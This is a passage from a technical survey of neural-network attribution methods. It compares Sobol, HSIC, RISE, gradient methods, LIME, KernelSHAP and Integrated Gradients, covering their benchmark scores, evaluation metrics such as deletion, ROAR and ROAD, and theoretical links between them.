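Sobol maps settle faster than RISE maps. After 7,000 passes, the ranking in a Sobol map had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking after 10,000 passes. For RISE the correlation was only 0.73, so much of a RISE ranking may still be due to chance at the recommended 8,000 masks.

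HSIC attribution, which Novello, Fel and Vigouroux introduced in *Making Sense of Dependence*, needs fewer passes. Its name comes from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of whether two quantities depend on each other in any way. The method compares all pairs among $p$ masked images. For cell $i$, a matrix $K_i$ records whether the two masks agree on that cell, and a matrix $L$ records how similar the two outputs are. If outputs tend to be more alike when the masks agree, the cell matters:

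$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \frac{1}{(p-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_i H L H),$$

where $H$ subtracts averages. If the entries of $L$ were just products of the two outputs, the score would approach one eighth of the squared difference between the average output with the cell kept and with it removed. Novello and colleagues use a Gaussian measure of similarity, which also picks up effects on the spread of the outputs. Each forward pass gives information about all 49 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, so they need only 764 or 1,536 passes.

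The method can also score pairs of cells. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers together had an interaction score of 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2.

### The scores on ImageNet

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, compared these methods with gradient methods on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. Their main measure is insertion minus deletion, for which higher is better. A second metric, μFidelity, blanks random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with the attribution of those pixels. A third, stability, is the distance between the map for an image and the map for a slightly noisy copy, so lower is better. The results for ResNet50 were:

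| Method | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity | Stability | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 46.6 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 41.5 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 42.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 368 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 456 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 578 |
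| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 626 |

On the main measure, RISE does much better than IG and the saliency map. But the gradient-free methods in the table don't always beat the gradient methods. Occlusion does worse than IG and takes nearly nine times as much computation. VarGrad and SquareGrad, which use gradients, do better than the gradient-free Sobol and HSIC. Like SmoothGrad, they compute derivatives for many noisy copies of the image, but VarGrad takes the variance of those derivatives and SquareGrad the average of their squares.

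RISE takes about 800 times as long as a saliency map. The ratio between HSIC and IG is less certain. Here HSIC takes more than ten times as long as IG, but in *Making Sense of Dependence* it was slightly faster, at 0.96 seconds per image against 1.02. The two tests ran on different GPUs, and they may also have differed in batch size, number of masks or number of integration steps.

On μFidelity, Sobol and HSIC come first, while RISE drops from first place to last, below the plain saliency map. Muzellec and colleagues found that this metric favours maps with fine detail. When they scored random maps unrelated to the image, a smooth blob got 0.14, and the same pixels scattered over the image got 0.31. That bias may hurt RISE, whose maps are smooth, but Sobol and HSIC score highest even though their maps are also built from coarse cells.

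The methods rank differently again on stability, with VarGrad and SquareGrad far ahead and IG last. These scores may be unreliable. On ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier, VarGrad scored about $10^{-10}$, which suggests that the metric does not correct for the scale of the map. If so, dividing every attribution by 1,000 would make a method look 1,000 times more stable.

RISE's lead over IG also depends on the network. It shrinks on ConvNeXt, where RISE scores 0.13 and IG scores 0.11. On a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches, IG is slightly ahead, with 0.19 against 0.18 for RISE.

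### Noise from pooling, and a filter to remove it

Muzellec and colleagues examined the spatial frequencies in the maps to find out why most gradient methods score low on ResNet50. Any heatmap is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad patches and high frequencies for variation from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had much more high-frequency content than those from gradient-free methods, and the excess was already present in the gradient.

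They trace it mainly to max-pooling, an operation that shrinks the image inside the network by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Suppose a derivative of 1 reaches a block of four values on the backward pass. The position that held the largest value receives 1, and the other three receive 0. This repeats over the whole image and makes a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling would instead give each position 0.25. Striding, which moves a filter or pooling block several pixels at a time, adds to the checkerboard pattern.

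The experiments support this explanation. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same excess of high frequencies, so training is not the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the excess considerably.

The zeros in the checkerboard are correct derivatives. A tiny change to one of the three smaller values has no effect on the output, though a large change might make that value the new maximum. So calling the pattern noise is a judgment about which changes matter. To justify that judgment, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict the output for slightly altered images. The predictions got only slightly worse when they removed the gradient's high frequencies, but much worse when they shuffled the gradient or set it to zero. The strength of this evidence depends on the alterations, because a smooth change to an image can't show whether the gradient's fine detail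 was right.

Their remedy, FORGrad, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, discards every frequency above a cut-off $\sigma$, and transforms the result back. They choose a cut-off for each network and method by maximising the insertion score minus the deletion score on a separate set of 1,280 images.

| Method on ResNet50 | Unfiltered | Filtered | Seconds per 100 images, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
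| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48.3 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 40.6 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 40.9 |

Filtered SmoothGrad gets most of the way to RISE's score of 0.41 in about a thirteenth of the time. Even a filtered saliency map, which takes under a hundredth of a second per image, does better than unfiltered IG. The filter does not improve VarGrad or SquareGrad, and it is less useful on other networks. On the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, IG rises only from 0.19 to 0.21, and on ConvNeXt it falls from 0.11 to 0.07.

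The filter has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. IG generally loses completeness, because that property depends on the true derivatives along the path and the filter changes them. The choice of cut-off also ties the method to one metric. On μFidelity, the filter slightly lowers the scores of IG, from 0.39 to 0.38, and SmoothGrad, from 0.45 to 0.44.

### Do the metrics favour methods that delete?

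RISE and the deletion metric both black out parts of an image and measure how the model's output changes. Muzellec and colleagues concede that gradient-free methods may do well because they optimise something close to what the metrics measure.

The clearest support comes from text. Fel and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews, then removed up to 20 words from the reviews in order of attribution and tracked the model's score. Occlusion did best with 0.531, against 0.684 for saliency and 0.689 for IG (lower is better). Occlusion for text removes one word and measures the drop in the score, which is the same as the first step of the test.

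The evidence from images is mixed. On deletion alone, where lower scores are better, Fel and colleagues found IG almost level with Sobol on a ResNet50 (0.123 against 0.121) and ahead of every gradient-free method on the other three networks. Although occlusion resembles the deletion metric, it scored 0.350, worse than removing pixels at random (0.235). Petsiuk and colleagues had measured 0.142 for occlusion on another version of ResNet50, so the result must depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

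Most of RISE's advantage over IG comes from insertion. In the ResNet50 results of *Making Sense of Dependence*, RISE beats IG by 0.024 on deletion and by 0.168 on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that maps spread over a wide area, like RISE's, score better on insertion because they restore useful context along with the object.

The replacement value matters too. Muzellec and colleagues repeated their comparison, replacing the missing pixels with random noise instead of zero. RISE fell from 0.41 to 0.34, the saliency map only from 0.18 to 0.17, and IG from 0.24 to 0.06. IG probably fell the most because it usually takes zero as its baseline, so its attributions describe the effect of setting pixels to zero and are less relevant when pixels are replaced with noise.

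A more basic objection, raised in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), applies to any method under test. Deletion and insertion give the network images unlike those it was trained on, so a drop in the score may come from the loss of important pixels or from the unfamiliarity of a photograph full of black dots. The random maps of Muzellec and colleagues show the size of this effect. Deleting pixels in the order given by a random blob scored 0.205, while scattering the same pixels over the image scored 0.138. A real saliency map scored 0.127. On deletion, then, any map that scatters its pixels can gain most of the saliency map's advantage over a random blob. Subtracting deletion from insertion reduces the problem, since the two random maps then score −0.018 and 0.041, against 0.189 for the saliency map.

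### Retraining the network: ROAR and ROAD

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a way to separate the two causes. Its procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every image with the method under test, replaces the top fraction with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, the missing pixels must have carried information if its accuracy falls, and a larger fall indicates a better method.

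This takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a new network at each level of removal, with several training runs to average out chance. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three runs each, 120 training runs in total. That was too many for ImageNet, so the test used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

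IG did poorly there, despite satisfying completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed in IG's order of importance, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until 70% of them were gone. At first sight, this means that the pixels IG ranks highest hardly matter.

The result can also be read another way, because ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one the method explained. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them. A perfect explanation gives all the credit to that pixel. But when ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the other, and accuracy stays the same. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly redundant.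 Removing the pixels ranked highest by IG's scattered maps leaves many of their neighbours in place, while removing those ranked highest by a smooth map takes out a whole region and leaves little to reconstruct it from.

The 2021 experiments fit this explanation. The two leading methods were Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, and extremal perturbations, which search for an optimal mask. Both produce smooth maps. Smoothing the maps of InputIBA, a slightly weaker method, made it perform as well as they did.

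Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a different leak, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method marks the exact outline of a bird, the altered image has a bird-shaped hole, and a network can learn to recognise it. Accuracy then stays high and a good explanation gets a bad score. Their replacement test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the hole is hard to see. The filled image looks natural enough to test on the original network without retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. They also found that the ranking of methods varies less with the way pixels are removed under ROAD.

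However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps. This makes them a poor check on gradient filtering, because filtering blurs a map and could improve its score on either test without bringing it any closer to what the network does. Insertion and deletion may have a similar problem. Muzellec and colleagues' random blobs show that smoothness alone does not improve scores on those metrics, but not whether blurring a map that already contains some information improves its score more than it should.

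### The ranking in 2026

ROAD is still in use. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) adds a layer that blurs the network's internal features during training. Saliency maps and IG became more stable than with the same training without the blur, and ROAD showed no loss of faithfulness. Because ROAD scores blurry maps higher, this result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would otherwise be.

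The tests in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) used a vision transformer and 565 ImageNet photographs. One metric, pixel flipping, resembles deletion, and lower scores are better. Over the first 20% of pixels, the plain gradient scored 8.08 and SmoothGrad 7.02. KernelSHAP, a gradient-free method that fits a model to masked images, scored 7.50 and took six times as long as SmoothGrad. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation had the best score, 6.43, and took a tenth of a second per image. It sends scores backward through the network by special rules, much as DeepLIFT does. As on ResNet50, the ranking depended on the metric. KernelSHAP did best when the test was whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, with 96% against 71% for SmoothGrad.

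Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used artificial images in which the position of the informative pixels is known. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels, and its class depends on a four-pixel shape. Katakam scored each map by its overlap with the shape, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. When the shape appeared at random positions, IG was by far the best method, with an overlap of 0.540, against 0.225 for the saliency map and 0.061 for random scores. When the shape stayed in place but multiplied the random background instead of adding to it, IG's overlap fell to 0.048, below the 0.060 for random scores.

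The deletion and insertion metrics did not show that failure. In the multiplied images, IG did better than random scores on both deletion (0.460 against 0.547, where lower is better) and insertion (0.636 against 0.585, where higher is better). The metrics could still be right, since the network may have used pixels outside the shape.

The result of another test by Katakam is harder to dismiss. A ResNet-18 classified rendered scenes by whether metal or rubber objects dominated, with 92% accuracy. IG's highest-scoring pixel fell on a relevant object in 29% of the scenes, compared with 16% for random scores, so IG's maps contained some information. Yet the saliency map, IG and the random scores all had the same deletion score (0.479) and the same insertion score (0.503).

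## Fitting a simple model to masked inputs: LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP, like RISE, run a network on many randomly masked inputs. Unlike RISE, they then fit a small linear model to the outputs and use its coefficients as attributions. Neither method needs gradients or access to the network's weights. Even so, one version of LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, and for some functions KernelSHAP gives the same scores as IG.

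### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A mask $z$ has a 1 for each part to keep and a 0 for each part to remove. Removing a word means deleting it, and removing a superpixel means painting it grey. After running the network on many randomly masked copies, LIME fits the linear model

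$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,\,x_z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $x_z$ is the masked input, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Copies that resemble the original get more weight in the fit. The coefficient $\phi_i$ estimates how much the output rises when part $i$ is present. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a few parts (ten in one of the image examples) and gives the rest a score of 0.

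Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, which its accuracy alone did not reveal.

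The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of superpixels accounts for the label, because the tone covers the whole image. The linear model $g$ may also fit badly if the network is strongly nonlinear near the input, although users can check this by comparing $g$ with the network's outputs on the samples. LIME's running time depends on the model being explained. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest, but about 10 minutes for one of Inception, a deep image classifier.

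The neighbourhood size $\sigma$ affects the scores too. Take $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the function that max-pooling computes, at the input $(2, 1)$, with 0 standing for an absent feature. The output is 2 with both features, 2 with only $x_1$, 1 with only $x_2$, and 0 with neither. Suppose LIME uses each of these four masks once, and each removal multiplies the weight by $r$, so that the weights are 1, $r$, $r$ and $r^2$. The best linear fit has the coefficients

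$$\phi_1 = 1 + \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

For a very small neighbourhood, $r$ is near 0 and the scores approach $(1, 0)$, the result of removing one feature at a time. With $r = 1/2$, they are 1.33 and 0.33. With $r = 1$, where all masks count equally, they are 1.5 and 0.5. The scores add up to 2, the full rise in the output, only in this last case, so LIME generally lacks completeness.

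### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the max example there are two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 2 and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ adds another 1. The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

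Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied these values to explanations under the name SHAP. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only Shapley values have the linear form of $g$ and satisfy three properties: the scores add up to the output, features missing from the input score 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before. LIME with its usual weights must therefore violate at least one of these properties, and in the max example its scores don't add up to the output.

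To see whether people find the result reasonable, Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide credit in simple cases. In one, three men answer five, four and no questions correctly, and the group earns 5 dollars based on the highest score. Shapley values give the first man 3 dollars and the second man 2. IG, with no correct answers as the baseline, would give the first man all 5. The participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence about what people consider fair, but a faithful description of a network may not look fair.

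The formula is expensive. With 20 features it needs the outputs for $2^{20}$ sets, about a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that. One way out is to sample random orders. KernelSHAP instead fits LIME's linear model with different weights. A mask that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

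The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $d$, so the fit must exactly match the model's outputs for the empty and full masks. In the max example, this sets $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$. The two remaining masks have equal weight, so KernelSHAP minimises $(2 - \phi_1)^2 + (1 - \phi_2)^2$ under that condition. This gives the Shapley values, $\phi_1 = 1.5$ and $\phi_2 = 0.5$.

With 15 features, KernelSHAP gives a mask that keeps or removes just one feature 1,716 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. LIME also favours masks that remove few features, but gives hardly any weight to masks that keep few. KernelSHAP computes exact Shapley values if it uses every mask, and estimates them if it samples masks. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling feature orderings did to reach similar accuracy.

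### What "absent" means

Computing $v(S)$ requires running the network with some features missing, which most networks can't do. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to replace the missing features. The simplest is to insert fixed baseline values, as IG does. Another is to draw values at random from the data and average the network's outputs. The third also averages over the data, but only over cases that match the features still present.

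The choice can change which features get credit. Suppose a network computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data and average 0. At the input $(1, 1)$ the scores are:

| Absent features | Output with only $x_2$ present | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random draws from the data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draws that match the present features | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

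In the last row, a feature that the network never uses receives half the credit, because knowing that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$. The other definitions avoid this, but they run the network on inputs such as $(0, 1)$, which never occur in the data. Deletion has the same problem, because it runs the network on photographs full of black dots. The first two rows are better for someone who wants to know what the network computes, as long as its behaviour on such inputs is informative.

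Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with matching draws, but these are hard to estimate, so in practice they assume that the features are independent and use ordinary random draws. This takes more computation than a fixed baseline, because 100 draws per mask require 100 forward passes. If they also assume that the network is linear, one pass per mask with the average values is enough.

### A version of LIME that equals SmoothGrad

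Masks switch features on and off, but LIME can also work with small random changes to continuous features. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied such a version, which they call C-LIME. It draws points $a$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and fits $w^\top a + b$ to the outputs $f(a)$. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives at the same kind of points, here with their signs kept. With unlimited samples the two give the same result:

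$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

The second equality follows from ordinary linear regression. C-LIME minimises $\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(a) - w^\top a - b)^2\bigr]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)] - w^\top x$. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$.

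SmoothGrad's half of the proof uses Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $\nabla p(a) = -\Sigma^{-1}(a - x)\,p(a)$ and vanishes far from $x$, so

$$\int \nabla f(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,\nabla p(a)\,da = \Sigma^{-1}\!\int f(a)\,(a - x)\,p(a)\,da.$$

The left side is the average gradient, and the last integral is the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$.

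For example, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give 0.5 for a single ReLU at $x = 0$. SmoothGrad averages the derivative, which is 1 for positive $a$ and 0 for negative $a$. C-LIME divides the covariance by the variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance is the average of $a \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, and this product equals $a^2$ half the time and 0 otherwise, so the covariance is $\sigma^2/2$ and the ratio is 0.5.

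Integration by parts requires a function without jumps. ReLU networks meet this requirement, but a function that switches from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$ doesn't. Its derivative is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives 0, while C-LIME with $\sigma = 1$ gives a slope of 0.40. LIME therefore has an advantage for models such as decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps.

C-LIME drops LIME's on/off masks, its weighting by closeness and its limit on the number of features. It also skips the step in which the usual LIME software sorts continuous features into bins before fitting. So the theorem doesn't mean that a LIME map made of superpixels matches a SmoothGrad map. The scores also have different meanings, since C-LIME measures sensitivity to small changes, whereas a mask coefficient measures the effect of having the feature at all. Agarwal and colleagues show that adding a penalty of $\lambda$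 times the squared length of $w$ to C-LIME replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$. If every feature has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

They also prove that both explanations are stable. When the input changes slightly, the expected scores change by at most an amount proportional to the size of that change and to the largest gradient. More noise lowers this limit.

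### The price of doing without gradients

In practice both methods use a limited number of samples, $n$. Agarwal and colleagues derive how many are enough to bring the scores within a distance $\epsilon$ of their expected values, except with probability $\delta$:

$$n_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \ge C\,\frac{G^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{C-LIME}} \ge C\,\frac{d}{m^2}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta}.$$

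$C$ is a constant that may differ between the two bounds, $G$ is the largest size of the gradient, and $m$ depends on $\epsilon$, the noise and the length of the input. With everything else fixed, the number for SmoothGrad grows with $\ln d$ and the number for C-LIME with $d \ln d$. With $\delta = 0.05$, raising $d$ from 10 to 1,000 features multiplies the SmoothGrad number by 1.9 and the C-LIME number by 187.

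Fewer samples than these might suffice, so the bounds alone don't prove that C-LIME is less efficient. But a simple function shows that the gap is real. Let $f$ be the sum of $d$ ReLUs, one for each feature, and explain it at zero. In SmoothGrad, each sampled derivative is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25 for any $d$. In C-LIME, the other features also change the output, and the part of their effects that the linear fit misses acts as noise. For large samples, the variance of a slope is about $0.27 + 0.09(d - 1)$, divided by the number of samples.

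With one feature, C-LIME and SmoothGrad are almost equally accurate. With 100 features, C-LIME needs about 37 times as many samples for the same accuracy, because a forward pass returns a single number that mixes the effects of all the features, whereas a backward pass returns a derivative for each one. A SmoothGrad sample takes as much computation as two or three forward passes, so C-LIME needs 12 to 19 times as much computation overall.

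This is barely noticeable on small problems. In experiments on networks with 2 to 15 input features, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two explanations agreed after about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds suggest, although SmoothGrad still converged faster.

### Shapley values and IG as averages over paths

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) compared Shapley values with the method behind IG six years before Sundararajan co-authored the IG paper. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* describes both as integrals of the derivative from the baseline to the input. If these two points are opposite corners of a box, IG follows the diagonal, while the Shapley value averages over all routes along the edges. Only one feature changes along an edge, so the integral of its derivative is the output at the end minus the output at the start, and Shapley values can be computed without gradients.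 Along the diagonal all the features change at once, so IG needs derivatives to separate their effects.

Economists knew the diagonal version as the Aumann–Shapley value, after a 1974 book. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that this value avoids the exponential computation needed for exact Shapley values, which depend on $d\,2^{d-1}$ differences between outputs. If we divide the box into a fine grid, random routes along the grid's edges concentrate around the diagonal, and for well-behaved functions the average attribution along them approaches the IG score. IG thus resembles a Shapley value that adds each feature in many small steps.

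The two differ on the max example. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, $x_1$ is always the larger input, so the derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, weight halved for each removal | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
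| IG | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every row is correct. The first row gives the drop in output when each input is removed, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Shapley values also credit $x_2$ because $x_2$ alone would raise the output to 1. IG credits only the input that controls the output along its path. The last two rows satisfy completeness, a premise of the theorem on what IG and SHAP cannot reveal about a network.

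Sun and Sundararajan prove that the diagonal (IG) and the edges (Shapley values) always give the same scores if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function, which contains products of different variables but no powers, and functions of one variable each. In their example, a firm's spending on imports is the product of quantity, price and exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. IG and Shapley values both give 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

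Even when the two methods agree, their scores may not show how a function combines its inputs. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, both methods give each input 0.5 for $x_1x_2$ and also for $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, although the inputs interact only in the first function. Methods that remove passages from prompts address this by scoring interactions separately.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

For a linear function $f = w^\top x + b$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ along every edge and along the diagonal, so IG and Shapley values both equal $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Gradient times input gives the same result if "input" means the difference from the baseline. If random draws replace the fixed baseline, $x'_i$ becomes the feature's average.

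In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared the methods on features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They trained probes, small classifiers that use these features to predict whether a film review is positive. On a linear probe, SHAP, IG and gradient times input gave identical results, which follows from the algebra. On a probe with 32 hidden ReLU units, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

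Some of that gap may come from the software. The SHAP values for the nonlinear probe came from a fast approximation based on DeepLIFT, which is not exact and, unlike KernelSHAP, is not gradient-free.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. For the nonlinear probe, the SHAP and IG rankings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of these effects, and the signs of the scores did not reliably predict their direction. The two methods' rankings therefore matched each other better than they matched the effects measured in GPT-2. However, SHAP and IG explained the probe, while the test changed GPT-2, so the scores could describe the probe well and still fail to predict the effects if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

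### Different answers for the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such differences occur by comparing LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain derivative, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and IG on the same predictions. They ran the sampling methods either until the scores settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement they found.

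On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings of the seven features. On a classifier of news topics, the average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273 for LIME and 0.113 for KernelSHAP. On ImageNet photographs, the correlation between IG and SmoothGrad across all pixels was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, the plain derivative consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with IG, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The plain derivative and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and IG measure contribution, so the two pairs would disagree even on a linear function. Disagreement between them therefore can't show that either method is wrong.

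Users often lack a way to resolve conflicts between explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into explanations that disagreed. In a follow-up study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, they chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation itself. Of 14 participants who met the problem in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also manipulate explanations from both families to mislead users.

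Artificial data with known answers offer a more direct comparison. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained networks on 20 features, of which only five or six mattered, and scored each method by its rank correlation with the true importance of the features. The times are for a whole dataset:

| Method | Linear data | Data with interactions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.230 | 14–15 |
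| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.466 | 33 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.431 | 0.01 |

LIME does best on linear data and worst when features interact, as expected of a linear fit. SHAP, again in its fast approximation, beats IG on both but takes over 16 times as long. As in the 2004 ecology simulation, errors in what the network learned count against the method. When features interact, LIME gives 63% of its total score to the 14 features that have no effect, compared with the 70% they would get if the score were spread evenly over all 20.

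Katakam found much smaller differences with ROAR on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card defaults. Katakam ranked the features once for each method, by their average scores over many people. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit card data. IG did best on the income data and LIME on the credit card data.

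## A theorem on what Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot tell

IG and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the class of possible networks is rich enough, a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes. For example, a high score for a feature doesn't reliably indicate that the output would fall if that feature went down a little.

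### Two functions with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75).$$

The second function, $g$, rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the only feature a score of 1 in both cases. For $g$, IG averages a slope of 2 over the first three quarters of the path and a slope of −2 over the last quarter, which gives $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. The Shapley value is $g(1) - g(0) = 1$.

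Near the input, $f$ increases with $x$ and $g$ decreases, so lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 takes $f$ down to 0.9 and $g$ up to 1.2. We can therefore tell them apart with a single forward pass at 0.9, or with the plain derivative at the input, which is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$.

### The theorem and its proof

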